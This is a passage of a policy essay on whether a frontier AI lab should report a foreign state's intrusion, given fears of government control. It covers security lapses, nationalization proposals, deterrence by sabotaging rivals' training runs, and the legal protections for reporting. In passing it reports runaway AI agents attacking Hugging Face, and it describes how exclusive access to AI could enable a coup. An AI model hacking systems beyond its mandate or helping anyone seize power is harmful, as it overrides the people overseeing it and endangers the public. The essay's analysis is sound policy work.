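The flaws at OpenAI show what a thief could have done, and a phishing email shows only that somebody tried. Ding's conviction is solid evidence, but it concerns one employee at one company. The remaining evidence is testimony from unnamed people, most of whom had left the jobs they were describing, and readers can't check it. The Harrises also redacted many passages, understandably. Their strongest material concerns sabotage, because they inspected a data center in November 2024. A former operator on the visit thought an attack costing about $20,000 could disable a $2 billion facility, and its security chief guessed that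 repairs would take at least six months.

Even so, the claim about penetration could well be true, because so many people know the secrets. Suppose that 1,000 people at a lab know a method, and that each has a 0.3% chance in a given year of passing it to a foreign state, through greed, pressure or carelessness. The chance that at least one does is about 95%. If each person's chance is 0.03%, it falls to about 26%. Whether "almost certainly" is justified therefore depends on the chance per person, which nobody has published.

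Several interviewees also spoke about what officials would do if they knew. A former executive at the Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon's office for buying commercial technology, said that legislators would have a "significant appetite to shut this all down", meaning they would want to move the riskiest research out of the companies. The former defense official said almost the same thing about tighter controls, so the two may be one person. Either way, this directly supports the idea that bad news about lab security would lead to government control.

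A former OpenAI researcher, by contrast, guessed that OpenAI's leaders expected at most a light penalty from the government for bad security, and that they feared falling behind in the race much more. He admitted that he had no direct knowledge of their thinking. If he is right, fear of government control did not shape the company's behavior.

### Milder proposals

In November 2024, between the essay and the Gladstone report, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, a bipartisan panel that advises Congress, made a similar idea its leading recommendation. It asked Congress to fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI, with multiyear contracts for leading AI and cloud companies and the Pentagon's highest priority rating for the supplies they need. Congress doesn't have to follow the commission's advice, and two years later it had not created the program.

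The Commission's proposal focused on speed, which Harris and Harris think is the wrong place to start. They argue that until the labs are secure, faster American progress helps China at least as much as the United States. They want the government to delay China's program and secure the labs before it pushes ahead.

Jason Ross Arnold, a political scientist at Virginia Commonwealth University, has written extensively about the harms of excessive government secrecy, yet he wants much more secrecy for AI. He proposes leaving low-risk models almost alone. Developers of medium-risk models would have to publish safety evaluations, while the state enforced secrecy around the models' weights and new methods. The riskiest models would need government-audited data centers, federal clearances for staff and a new classification system that treats models as state secrets. He describes the government's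 share of the cost as a co-investment in the labs and thinks a full Manhattan Project "may not be necessary".

These three writers' accounts of poor lab security aren't independent. Arnold takes most of his evidence from Gladstone. He also calls the labs "the security equivalent of swiss cheese", a phrase that Aschenbrenner's essay had quoted from the investor Marc Andreessen. Andreessen went on to say that the labs were fully penetrated, which he described as his own assumption.

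### The argument for public ownership

The left's case for control has little to do with spies. *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (Ackerman, 2026), an October 30 column by national security journalist Spencer Ackerman for the news site Zeteo, starts from Anthropic's draft bill, which would let regulators block a model that risked killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing $1 billion in damage. Ackerman reads this as permission to kill 50, which is unfair because a threshold for one regulator's power doesn't legalize everything below it. His better argument is that people outside the labs can't tell whether they are watching a dangerous project or a fraud, since some AI researchers say their own products might kill everyone, while skeptics suspect that such talk is meant to inflate share prices. He thinks neither belongs in the hands of a few very rich men.

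Many readers thought he was proposing a bailout. He replied on November 2 in *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations* (2026), where he blamed himself for the confusion and said that the owners should get nothing. A reader had told him about the large sums France paid owners when it nationalized industries in the 1980s. He called the issue a question of sovereignty and named the Defense Production Act as the means of confiscation. Neither the Act in its present form nor the Constitution's rule on compensation would allow the government to confiscate the companies without paying their owners.

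Senator Bernie Sanders has a more moderate plan, though it still goes well beyond anything Washington has done. According to Reason's *No One Can Control the Future* (2026), a hostile account, the largest AI companies would pay a one-time 50% tax in shares. A public fund would hold the shares, and the government would get board seats and the power to block decisions. Wilkins and Tucker (2026), in *How Public Equity Can Promote a Revived American Democracy*, argue more generally that government stakes in companies have civic benefits. Kalash (2026), in *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?*, reports that OpenAI has discussed giving the government just 5%. He thinks a small stake without votes could win the companies some public trust.

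A lab's report of a state intrusion would do little to advance any of these plans. It would strengthen the case for putting the labs under the Pentagon and the NSA, and Ackerman complains that the industry is already embedding itself in the security state. He and Aschenbrenner both want a government takeover, but one that satisfied either of them would probably dismay the other.

### Does better security require government control?

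Many of the improvements that Aschenbrenner and the Harrises want don't require a takeover. Whether or not a national project goes ahead, Harris and Harris want the government to regularly share threat intelligence with the labs, have the NSA work with them and test their defenses, and subsidize tools that make secure research less tedious. Most of the energy, defense and national security specialists they asked, including some inside the government, doubted that the government could run such a project well from day to day. The brothers would limit officials to high-level supervision and to monitoring security, control of the AI and the chain of command.

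A lab can also greatly reduce the risk of a leak by limiting who knows a secret, which it can do without asking anyone's permission. If only 50 of the 1,000 people in the earlier example know the secret, the risk falls from 95% to about 14%.

Aschenbrenner explains why labs don't do more about security on their own. A measure that slows a lab by 10% may make it lose the race to its rivals, even though the country would gain if every lab accepted the delay. He compares keeping 90% of the progress with keeping none because China steals it all, but the delay can be worthwhile with less theft than that. If the country's edge is the progress it makes multiplied by the share that doesn't leak, and half now leaks, a 10% slowdown is worth it as long as it brings leakage below about 44%. If only a tenth leaks, the slowdown would at best break even, and only by stopping every leak. This is a good argument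 for a rule that binds every lab equally, and such a rule would leave the companies separate and privately owned.

The security case for merging the labs is that, while they are separate, a thief may need to rob only one of them. If five labs each run an independent 30% risk of losing equally valuable secrets, the chance that at least one does is about 83%. A single project would then be safer even at a 50% risk, though a thief who got in could take everyone's work.

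The government probably does have to be closely involved in defending a lab against a state's top-priority attack. Shareholders could still own the lab, as they do at defense contractors, but its researchers would lose much of their freedom. The brothers acknowledge that clearance requirements would be a large problem, because a senior researcher told them that well over half of the researchers at leading labs were born abroad. They therefore want a faster clearance process and wider use of the limited permits that let foreigners work at the national laboratories.

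### Would the government keep the secrets better?

Aschenbrenner concedes that the government's own security record isn't perfect, and his list of successful espionage includes the theft of 22 million security clearance files from federal computers. The Office of Personnel Management, which kept the files, disclosed the breach in 2015, and American officials suspected China. The files covered people's debts, relatives and foreign contacts. A government project would collect the same information about AI researchers, and anyone who stole it could use it to choose which of them to bribe or threaten.

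The intelligence agencies have also lost their own tools. In 2016 a group called the Shadow Brokers began publishing hacking tools taken from the NSA, and the WannaCry and NotPetya attacks of 2017 used one of them. In 2017 WikiLeaks published a large collection of CIA hacking tools that Joshua Schulte, a CIA programmer, had stolen. The agency's internal review found the same problems that critics see at the labs. Staff had shared administrator passwords, the most sensitive tools had not been kept apart from one another, and the CIA might never have noticed the theft if the thief had quietly given the files to a foreign state.

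The Manhattan Project's record on secrecy is mixed. Aschenbrenner tells how Fermi reluctantly agreed in 1940 not to publish his graphite measurements. German physicists got the same measurement wrong and turned to heavy water, which set back their bomb. Historians still argue about how much this mattered, but the scientists had agreed among themselves to keep quiet before the full government effort began. The worst leaks came later, from inside the government project. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos whom the British had vetted, gave the Soviet Union a detailed description of the plutonium bomb, and the first Soviet bomb, tested in 1949, was nearly a copy.

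These failures don't show how often the government loses secrets, because nobody publishes a list of the ones it has kept. Spies also try harder against the NSA than against a startup. The government would probably do better than the labs do now at protecting model weights, which can be secured with guards and isolated networks. Its advantage is less clear for research ideas, because people carry them in their heads, and Fuchs and Schulte both had official permission to work where they did.

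### The forecasts at the end of 2026

Aschenbrenner gave dates, so his predictions can be checked against events.

| What he predicted in June 2024 | When | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| The labs leak key breakthroughs to China | By mid-2026 | No public confirmation. Harris and Harris thought it had happened by 2025 |
| A frightening demonstration, such as AI hacking critical systems by itself | Before the government moves | The closest match is the July attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents |
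| Washington becomes alarmed | 2026 or 2027 | Partly. The White House created the Super Intelligence Force, but the president promised never to stifle AI |
| The labs merge into a national effort | By 2027 or 2028 | Not begun. Six rival companies signed a voluntary accord |
| A few hundred researchers move to a secure site | Between late 2026 and 2028 | No public sign |

He was right that something would get Washington's attention, but so far it has been runaway agents more than spies. The one public spying scare, over the recorder at OpenAI, has not changed that.

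His technical forecasts are disputed. An article in Lawfare, a publication on national security law, called claims of AGI by 2027 too bullish and said that his case rested on several leaps of faith. Insiders' narrower expectations about AI-written code have roughly held. Employees at frontier labs told Harris and Harris in February 2025 that AI wrote as much as half of their lab's code and would write 75% by the end of that year. Anthropic has since reported that AI wrote more than 80% of the code it merged in May 2026.

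The prediction can already be called fulfilled under a loose definition of nationalization. Like The Cairo Review, Kalash uses the word broadly. He counts equity stakes, export controls, purchasing and national security vetoes as nationalization, and says that it "has already begun". Aschenbrenner predicted something more specific. If the leading labs are still competing with one another at the end of 2028, his forecast will have failed, however many accords they have signed.

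## The case against government control

Opponents of government control can accept that foreign spies want the labs' secrets. Most argue that officials would do more damage by taking charge, for reasons that concern the economy, politics, privacy and relations with China. Few had intrusion reports in mind, and an argument against nationalizing a lab isn't necessarily an argument for hiding a break-in. A lab that agrees with them still has to work out what their objections imply about reporting.

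### What state ownership does to an industry

Adam Thierer, a technology policy analyst at the free-market R Street Institute, makes the economic objection in *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). He wrote it in June, a week after Senator Sanders proposed taking half of the largest AI companies' shares. He opposes both outright government ownership and the softer version, in which the government takes stakes or a cut of the profits.

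His main argument is that nobody knows in advance which ideas will work. Competition shows which ones do, because many firms try and many fail. Some of today's leading labs were unknown to the public a few years ago. When the government owns part of the industry, officials have to decide which firms and designs to support, and the reviews and licenses that follow make it harder for new labs to start.

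Thierer also expects the companies to capture the officials. He cites the economist Alfred Kahn, who wrote in 1971 that a regulator responsible for an industry's performance gradually comes to equate the public's interest with the interests of existing companies. President Carter later put Kahn in charge of the Civil Aeronautics Board, which controlled airline routes and fares. Kahn decided that the only solution was to abolish the board, and he helped to do so. Security rules for AI could create the same problem. If a mandate required data centers that only the largest labs could afford, officials who depended on those labs might not be very concerned when smaller labs gave up.

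His argument about foreign competition is less convincing because it ignores theft. He says that the United States leads because private firms move fast, and that it would lose this advantage by copying the centralized methods of authoritarian states. But speed helps only if American companies can keep their discoveries from being stolen. By the same arithmetic as for Aschenbrenner's 10% slowdown, if half of what the labs discover leaks, government control that slowed progress by 30% would have to cut that share to below about 29% to be worthwhile. Nobody has measured the slowdown or the leakage, so on this point the economic objection and the case for a government project both rest on guesses.

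A government that both regulates a company and owns part of it has a conflict of interest. The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, warns that a regulator may hesitate to enforce rules that would lower the company's value, and that purchasing officials may favor the company. At the valuation reported in September, a 5% stake in Anthropic would be worth about $45 billion. If news of a stolen model cut the company's value by a tenth, the public's stake would lose $4.5 billion, so officials would have a reason to keep the lab's confidential report of the theft from becoming public. A nervous lab might welcome that secrecy, but it would be bad for the lab's customers.

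Government stakes in companies have already led to political interference. The administration used its golden share in U.S. Steel to stop the company from closing an Illinois plant that Thierer says was unprofitable. According to the Hindustan Times editorial *The Socialist Temptation of Sam Altman*, the French government has used its stake in the carmaker Renault to prevent plant closures. The equivalent at an AI lab might be an order to keep a popular but insecure product running.

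One good answer from supporters of public ownership is the small, nonvoting stake that Kalash describes, with the returns going into a fund for things like worker retraining. This would avoid much of the interference but not the conflict of interest that Cato describes, since an owner without votes still loses money when the share price falls.

The other answer, from Kim's *Why we need a TVA for AI*, is historical. Kim recounts how President Wilson began a dam and factories at Muscle Shoals, on the Tennessee River, to make explosives during the First World War. Henry Ford tried to take them over in 1921, promising cheap fertilizer and a city with a million jobs. Congress turned him down, and the site later became part of the Tennessee Valley Authority, a public company that supplied cheap electricity and, in Kim's account, laid a foundation for growth. This is a fair reply to the claim that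 public ownership always fails. But engineers already knew how to build a dam, while AI researchers still disagree about how to build the next model, so Thierer's point about experimentation matters much more for the models than for the power plants and data centers that run them.

### Emil Michael's position

Emil Michael, the official designing the system for breach reports, rejected nationalization and government stakes on September 16. According to BOL News, he said he would rather let companies build products and have the government enforce existing law when something goes wrong. He called regulating in advance the European approach. He found the attack on Hugging Face concerning, but said, "I don't know what kind of regulation would stop that from happening."

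This offers some reassurance to a lab with a break-in to report, because the man who would receive the report doesn't want to run the company. But a few months earlier he had represented the Pentagon in its fight with Anthropic, so his objection to owning labs clearly doesn't rule out pressuring them. In the same interview, he warned against leaving too much power with a small group of AI executives. His doubts about regulation also apply better to runaway agents than to spies. Nobody had a tested method for containing a swarm of agents, whereas security engineers already know how to limit the data that can leave a building.

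He doesn't speak for the president either. Two weeks later, when asked about taking stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic, Trump answered, "I might. Maybe I could do that" (Stan, 2026, *Trump says the US might take a stake in OpenAI and Anthropic*).

### Did the labs bring this on themselves?

David Sacks, an investor who was Trump's AI and crypto czar until March 2026, blames the labs' leaders for the popularity of nationalization. In a June post on X, he wrote that the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic had begun to retract their predictions of mass job losses, but had already damaged public trust. *Former AI czar calls Sanders’ proposal for government equity a ‘stupidity tax’* (Ma, 2026) reports that he said he could almost support the plan as a "stupidity tax". He stopped short of backing it because he thinks a government that owned AI would use it to rewrite history, watch citizens and tie benefits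 to approved behavior.

The labs' leaders have also compared their product to weapons. In 2023 OpenAI's founders suggested that superintelligence might need an international inspectorate like the one for atomic energy, and in January 2026 Amodei likened selling advanced chips to China to selling nuclear weapons to North Korea. A listener who believes them could reasonably ask why a private company should own it. Alex Karp, who runs the military software company Palantir, predicted that if Silicon Valley took everyone's office jobs and also refused to work with the military, the government would nationalize its technology. Elon Musk called this a "good point", according to Futurism's *Insiders Afraid the Government Will Nationalize the AI Industry*.

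Comparing AI models to bombs could make an espionage report more dangerous for a lab by raising r, the chance from the earlier comparison that a report leads to government control. When trade secrets were stolen from Google, officials prosecuted the thief, and the theft of a model looks like a similar case if the company has described the model as an ordinary product. If the company has compared it to a bomb, officials may react as though a bomb had been stolen.

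Alarming talk would also raise d, the chance of control after officials discover a concealed theft, since hiding a stolen bomb looks worse than hiding a stolen product. Suppose r and d both double from the earlier invented figures, to 20% and 60%, while b, the chance of control if nobody finds out, stays at 4%. Silence is then safer only if the chance of discovery is below about 29%, compared with 23% before. Alarming talk makes control more likely whether the lab reports the theft or conceals it, but it only slightly strengthens the case for silence.

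Sacks may also give executives too much credit for the change of mood, since officials could have been reacting to the technology itself. In February 2025 Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the AI future, and he suggested that companies asking for regulation might want to crush their competitors. Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment* later reported that a new frontier model had led the administration to reconsider. The columnist discloses that his fiancé works at Anthropic. If officials changed their minds because of the model, quieter executives would only have delayed the change. And if executives took Sacks's advice and played down risks they believe in, officials would have worse information, which is also the main harm of hiding an intrusion.

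Sacks criticizes government power less consistently than his warnings suggest. The day after the Commerce Department forced Anthropic to cut off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June, he defended the administration and said "the ball is in Anthropic's court." In November, after Democrats won control of Congress, he put the chance of a major Democratic push for AI legislation at 100%. He expects that push to lead to a federal AI department that approves every frontier model and uses that power to censor speech, according to Freedom Bunker's *David Sacks Sounds Alarm Over Democrats’ Most Terrifying Censorship Plan Yet* (2026).

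Some of the plans he fears are real, but they don't all come from Democrats. Michigan's senator-elect, Abdul El-Sayed, ran on a cabinet-level agency that could inspect labs, block releases and order shutdowns. But leading Republican senators were already negotiating a bill with a Democrat that would let the government block unsafe models, subject to challenge in court. A Republican also co-sponsors the AI Kill Switch Act, which would let the Homeland Security secretary throttle or shut down AI products. Trump's Treasury secretary helped plan a regulator that would vet models. All of these proposals began without a spy scandal, so a lab couldn't stop them by keeping quiet about one.

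### What lab leaders say they want

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has been more open to government involvement than most executives. Just after the Pentagon's ultimatum to Anthropic expired in February 2026, he said he had long thought it "might be better if building AGI were a government project", though he added that this didn't seem very likely. According to SoylentNews, he said he could feel the threat of nationalization behind many of the questions people asked him on X. When a user asked in the same session whether OpenAI's contracts would force it to give the military access to human-level AI, Katherine Mulligan, who runs its national security partnerships, answered "No", because "We control which models we deploy."

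Altman has been offering the government a share of AI companies since at least early 2025, when he raised the idea with the Trump administration, according to *Trump signals interest in US govt holding stakes in leading AI companies* (Dlouhy, Hordern and Ghaffary). *Donald Trump, Bernie Sanders and Sam Altman are all talking* (Cappelletti and Kim, 2026) reports that in June 2026 Altman asked to meet Sanders and told him that he too wanted the public to own part of the industry, but couldn't support 50%. By July he was proposing that every leading AI company give the government 5%, according to *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government* (Moon, 2026).

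NetChoice, a trade group, calls government stakes "a Trojan horse for partial nationalization". The Hindustan Times editorial suggests that Altman wants cheaper loans, faster approvals and a government that couldn't let OpenAI fail. That may be right, but his statements and Mulligan's also fit a company that will share its profits as long as it keeps control of its decisions. If so, OpenAI should worry much more about a report that leads to vetting of its staff or orders about its models than about one that leads to a public shareholding. No lab executive is known to have said publicly that the prospect of nationalization would affect a decision to report an intrusion.

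### Surveillance and censorship

Before most frontier labs existed, civil-liberties groups were already suspicious of companies sharing intrusion data with the government. In 2015 the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), the American Civil Liberties Union and the Center for Democracy and Technology criticized the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act, a bill to protect companies that give officials information about cyber threats. They mainly objected that companies could pass on personal data along with technical clues, that the data would flow automatically to the NSA, and that police could use it to investigate crimes unrelated to hacking. Senator Ron Wyden said that without adequate privacy protections such a law was "a surveillance bill by another name". Congress passed the bill that December.

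EFF also doubted that sharing would do much for security. It said that the big breaches came from unencrypted files, neglected servers and employees who clicked on malicious links, and that a company could fix these problems without telling anyone. The same argument applies to a lab that leaves its weights on laptops. It is weaker when the attacker is an intelligence service, because a lab needs outside help to recognize methods that only the NSA has seen before.

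Government control of AI labs would be especially serious because people discuss illnesses, marriages and legal trouble with chatbots. Altman said in July 2025 that these conversations don't have the protection that talks with a doctor or lawyer do. OpenAI could have to produce them in a lawsuit. EFF argues that police should need a warrant for chat logs. It also wants chatbot companies to fight bulk demands, such as an order to identify everyone who asked about a certain subject.

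A lab can tell CISA which network addresses the hackers used, what software they left behind and which files they copied without including any users' conversations. The privacy risk comes later, when agents who search a server may take users' chats too, or a lab eager to show cooperation may hand over more than the law requires. If the hackers stole the chats, though, the users have already lost their privacy to a foreign government, and officials may be best placed to warn those in danger.

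Conservatives and libertarians make a similar argument about speech. The R Street Institute essay notes that the chairman of the Federal Communications Commission has threatened broadcasters' licenses over coverage he disliked, and predicts that officials with influence over AI labs would pressure them in the same way. It quotes Greg Lukianoff, who heads a free-speech group and fears that a government monopoly on advanced AI could "distort the production of knowledge itself". This is a strong objection to officials influencing what models are allowed to tell people, but a weak one to rules about physical and network security.

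### What happened to Google

Google's experience in 2010 is the best test of these worries. In mid-December 2009 the company discovered that hackers in China had broken into its corporate network and stolen intellectual property. It announced this on its blog on January 12, without directly accusing the Chinese government. It said the hackers had also targeted at least twenty other large companies and seemed to be mainly after the Gmail accounts of Chinese human rights activists. Google believed they had got into only two accounts and had seen subject lines but no messages. It said it would stop censoring its Chinese search engine even if that meant leaving the country, and in March it began sending mainland users to its Hong Kong site.

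Google was also working with American authorities. On February 4 the Washington Post reported, citing unnamed sources, that the company was arranging for the NSA to help it analyze the attack, under terms that would not let the agency see users' searches or email. The Electronic Privacy Information Center asked the NSA for its communications with Google. The agency refused to confirm or deny that it had any, so the center sued.

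In May 2012 a federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. ruled that the NSA could refuse to confirm or deny having records of its dealings with a company. The court accepted that merely admitting to such records could reveal which threats the NSA considered important to government systems. It also took seriously the agency's argument that companies might hesitate to approach it if the contact could become public. The ruling is reassuring for labs because an approach to the NSA is likely to stay secret, but that secrecy troubles civil libertarians because nobody outside can check what a company gave the agency in return for its help.

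In 2013 Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor, leaked documents that made the privacy groups' suspicion look reasonable. They showed that the agency collected data from Google and other companies under legal demands, and that it and its British counterpart were secretly tapping the links between Google's data centers abroad. But according to the leaked slides, the legal demands began in January 2009, almost a year before Google found the hackers, so at least that program didn't result from Google's decision to ask for help.

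The same year, American officials told the Post that the hackers had also reached a Google database with information about court-ordered surveillance. If they were right, the break-in was a serious national security problem, because Beijing could have learned which of its agents the FBI was watching. The government still did not take control of Google or impose a security mandate on it. This is a limited precedent, because Google wasn't a frontier AI lab at the time and no one was calling for a government-run project to build search engines. But it is one of the few cases in which a large American technology company promptly and publicly disclosed that hackers in a rival state had stolen from it.

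### Provoking a rival

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang (2025) accept much of Aschenbrenner's premise but reject his project. Hendrycks runs the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang ran the data company Scale AI at the time and now leads AI work at Meta. They agree that superintelligence could decide which country dominates the others, and they argue that no great power would therefore let a rival build it unopposed.

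*Superintelligence Strategy*, a 2025 paper by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, argues that a government has a strong motive to stop a rival's AI project if it expects the rival to gain permanent dominance or lose control of a dangerous AI. It could begin with spying and covert sabotage of training runs, move to open cyberattacks, and finally fire missiles at data centers. An American Manhattan Project for AI would need a compound so large that China couldn't miss it. The United States would then face an escalating conflict instead of the secure lead it had hoped for. The paper calls this standoff "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction" and compares it to nuclear deterrence.

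Some critics of government control object specifically to a national race for AI supremacy. They still want governments to track advanced chips, protect model weights from terrorists and build up domestic chip production, so a mandate to guard weights would fit their plan well.

The deterrence argument also implies that some espionage keeps the peace, because deterrence works only if each side can see roughly what the other is building. This is awkward for anyone defending a lab against spies. Beijing might be reassured if a Chinese agent learned that an American lab was years away from superintelligence. The intrusion would still harm the lab, and copying the weights goes far beyond checking on progress. But the argument gives a government some reason to respond to an intrusion by guarding the weights tightly without hiding the existence or scale of every project.

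The argument's weak point is its comparison with nuclear weapons. Everyone can agree that a missile launch has happened, but AI progress is gradual and a company can spread its training across many sites, so neither side would know when the other had crossed the line. China might also feel as threatened by five private labs racing toward superintelligence as by one public project. If so, the objection applies to the race itself, whether public or private, and nationalization could even help, because a single project is easier to slow down under a treaty.

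### Whether the warning creates the race

Other critics say that Aschenbrenner's forecast helps bring about what it predicts. They draw on Nathan Sears, a political scientist who studied how great powers responded to threats to all of humanity, from nuclear weapons to the hole in the ozone layer. In Sears's account (2023), governments tended to fail when each saw the danger mainly as a matter of its own national survival. Early proposals for international control of atomic energy failed for this reason, and an arms race followed. Governments did better on the ozone layer, which they treated more as a shared problem.

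One critic uses two neighboring countries to illustrate how much it matters whether a problem is labeled a national security threat. If a power station near the border kills ten people across it every year through pollution, nobody expects the other country to bomb it. If a missile kills five, bombing the launch site seems like an option. Calling superintelligence a matter of national security puts it in the same category as the missile, where haste and secrecy look justified and a pause looks like surrender. By the same critic's count, *Situational Awareness* mentions national security 31 times and humanity six times.

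Word counts are weak evidence, and the rivalry between the United States and China is older than Aschenbrenner's essay. Linwei Ding started copying Google's files two years before it was published. Critics of the security framing also need to explain what a government should call the theft of a model by a foreign intelligence service, if not a security problem. Their better point is about the further conclusions officials draw from the theft. A government can expel the spies and help the lab repair its network without concluding that it has to win a race.

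The recorder case at OpenAI, in which prosecutors backed down a month after the arrest, shows how quickly officials apply the label. A lab that publicly names a foreign state before it can be confident encourages the same haste.

### Too much power in one place

A single government project would also give one group of officials control over a technology that might overpower everybody else. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, 2025) explains how this could enable a coup. Anyone seizing power has always needed the cooperation of soldiers, police and officials, who can refuse. If AI systems could do their jobs, a leader with exclusive access to the best systems wouldn't need their consent.

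Aschenbrenner answers that the American government has a constitution, courts and a chain of command, while a chief executive might end up with the same power and none of these. This is a good argument against leaving superintelligence with one unregulated company, but a weaker one for merging all the companies. More people can object when there are several labs, a Congress that can question them and courts that can hear their complaints. A single project under the president would remove some of those people when the stakes are highest.

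In a 2024 essay, Davidson and Hadshar also doubted that merging the labs would clearly improve security. One project might be easier to guard than several, but it would also be a much more valuable target, so spies might try harder to break in. The earlier calculation in favor of a single project was based on the assumption that they would try equally hard either way.

### Objections to reporting, and objections to the response

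Most of these arguments are objections to what officials might do with a report. Only a few apply to the report itself, and those mostly concern what the lab puts in it and whom it tells.

| Objection | What it counts against | What it means for the report |
|---|---|---|
| Central control stifles new ideas | Nationalization, and rules only the largest labs can afford | Nothing |
| Owners make poor regulators | Government stakes | Nothing unless the government already owns a share |
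| Alarmed officials will overreact | Heavy measures after a scare | Describe what the intruder took, without comparisons to weapons |
| Sharing data enables surveillance | Bulk access to users' records | Leave out users' conversations, and ask for a warrant if officials want them |
| A national project provokes rivals | A race for supremacy | Name a foreign state in public only with good evidence |
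| Power becomes too concentrated | One merged project under the president | Tell more than one body, perhaps including Congress |

In the last row, the lab's interests conflict with the public's. A company that fears control would want as few people as possible to know about the intrusion. Somebody worried about unchecked government power should want more people to know, because if only the lab and the NSA know about a theft, they will settle the consequences in private.

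One sound argument for silence is that officials can't misuse information they don't have. A person who thinks government control would be a disaster might accept the theft of some secrets to avoid it. But silence also puts the lab's competitors at risk, because the spies can still use the same methods on them. Those competitors never agreed to take that risk and don't know they should be looking for an intrusion.

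## Legal protection for companies that report

Officials can encourage companies to report by promising in advance not to use the reports in certain ways. American law already contains several such promises, which protect a company fairly well against lawsuits, publicity and fines but barely address the four outcomes behind the fear of government control. Both of the main federal statutes also let officials use what companies tell them to write new security rules.

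### What the 2015 Act protects

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which privacy groups opposed as a surveillance bill, protects companies that voluntarily share "cyber threat indicators" and "defensive measures" with the government or each other. An indicator is information needed to describe a threat, such as the intruder's method, the flaw that let them in, or the harm they did, "including a description of the information exfiltrated". If hackers copied the weights of an unreleased model, the lab could tell officials which files they took and how, and these details would count as indicators.

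A company that removes irrelevant personal data and follows the Act's procedures gets these protections:

- Courts must dismiss a lawsuit over the act of sharing.
- The information is exempt from public-records requests.
- The company keeps its trade-secret rights and attorney-client privilege.
- Companies can warn each other without breaking antitrust law.
- No federal, state or local agency may use the information to regulate the company's lawful activities, and that includes enforcement actions.

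Perkins Coie's *President Trump Approves Short-Term Renewal Of CISA 2015* (2025), a law firm's summary, adds that federal agencies may use the information only for cybersecurity purposes. The statute also lets officials use it to avert a threat of death or serious economic harm, and to prosecute espionage and the theft of trade secrets, which a lab that a foreign state has stolen from would mostly want.

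The Act's protection from lawsuits is limited. A customer whose conversations the hackers stole can't sue the lab for telling the government, but can still sue it for poor security. The Act also covers only threats carried out on or through an information system, so it probably wouldn't protect a lab that reported that an employee had described a training method to a foreign agent over dinner.

To get the lawsuit protection, a company generally has to use the Department of Homeland Security's sharing system. That system shares information with the Departments of Commerce, Defense, Energy, Justice and the Treasury, and with the Office of the Director of National Intelligence. A lab that reports directly to the FBI keeps the other protections but loses protection from lawsuits. The channel with the best legal protection therefore sends the report to the most officials, including some from the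 agencies that labs find most alarming.

### How a protected report can still lead to new rules

The ban on regulatory use has an exception for agencies with specific authority over cybersecurity, which may use shared indicators to "inform the development or implementation of regulations." If two labs reported that spies had reached their weights through researchers' laptops, no agency could fine either lab based on its report. But an agency with that authority could use the two reports to write a rule ordering every lab to take its weights off laptops.

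This is a security mandate, usually the first outcome people fear, and Congress deliberately allowed it. For now the exception poses little threat to AI labs, because no federal agency has clear authority over their security. That would change as soon as Congress named a regulator.

The Act does not address classification or nationalization. It gives officials no new power to demand information from a company, but it leaves their powers under other laws unchanged. The FBI could therefore use an indicator that a lab shared to investigate espionage, and then seek a warrant for the lab's servers.

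The phone companies that Salt Typhoon hacked had the Act's protection. *Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September* (2026), an article from the law firm Wiley, credits the Act with a stronger response to that campaign. Companies worked with the FBI to contain the hackers in the United States, and 80 other countries with targeted networks received information. The FCC still imposed a security rule on the carriers, though it lasted only ten months. An industry can therefore face new rules even when the law protects its reports. The FCC acted after months of press coverage, so the rule isn't evidence that it used shared information against the companies that supplied it.

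### The expiry date

Congress wrote the Act to expire after ten years, on September 30, 2025. It lapsed during that autumn's government shutdown and again early in 2026, and Congress revived it for a few months each time. The February extension changed only the expiration date, according to the law firm Hunton's *Congress Extends Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 through September 2026*. A stopgap funding bill then moved the date again. Senator Rand Paul has blocked a longer renewal because he wants it to address his free speech concerns, according to Federal News Network's *CR extends cyber info sharing law through December* (2026).

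The Act now expires on December 11, 2026, and Congress had not renewed it by mid-November. MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension* reports that 35 business associations want the annual defense bill to extend it through 2035. The House has passed a version of the bill that does so. The Senate had not begun to debate its own version because a vote to open debate failed 50–46 in July for unrelated reasons.

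Information that a company shares before the Act expires stays protected afterwards. Information shared during a gap has no protection unless Congress renews the law retroactively, as it did in February. A lab that found a spy in mid-December could have to choose between waiting for Congress and reporting without protection.

The lapses in legal protection offer a rough test of how much it matters. Computer Weekly's *US punts renewal of threat data sharing law to September* says that the October 2025 lapse seems to have had little effect on sharing. But CSC 2.0 (2026), which continues the work of a congressional commission on cyber defense, reports that weaker liability protections have strained trust between government and industry. Both could be right, since a company may leave an automatic feed of suspicious network addresses running while its lawyers become more cautious about anything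 unusual. A report that a foreign state has stolen a model would be very unusual, so the effect on routine sharing is weak evidence of how a lapse would affect such reports.

### Reports under the federal incident law

CIRCIA, the 2022 law whose reporting rule is still awaiting approval, will require companies within its scope to report, and gives them stronger protection when they do. The reports are meant to help CISA spot trends across industries and warn other possible victims, according to Hunton's *CISA Plans to Finalize Cyber Incident Reporting Regulations in September 2026*.

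No government body may use information it obtained solely through a CIRCIA report to regulate the reporting company, including through enforcement. This limit does not apply to a regulator that lets companies satisfy its own reporting rules by filing with CISA. The report and any drafts prepared only for it cannot be used as evidence in court, and nobody can sue a company just for filing a report. CISA must also hide the victim's identity when it shares the information outside the federal government.

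The word "solely" limits this protection, so a regulator that learns the same facts from a newspaper or its own inspection can act on them. The original server logs and internal emails remain available to a plaintiff, because the company didn't create them for the report. CISA must also make each report available to other appropriate federal agencies within 24 hours. CIRCIA contains the same exception as the 2015 Act, so reports may inform new cybersecurity regulations.

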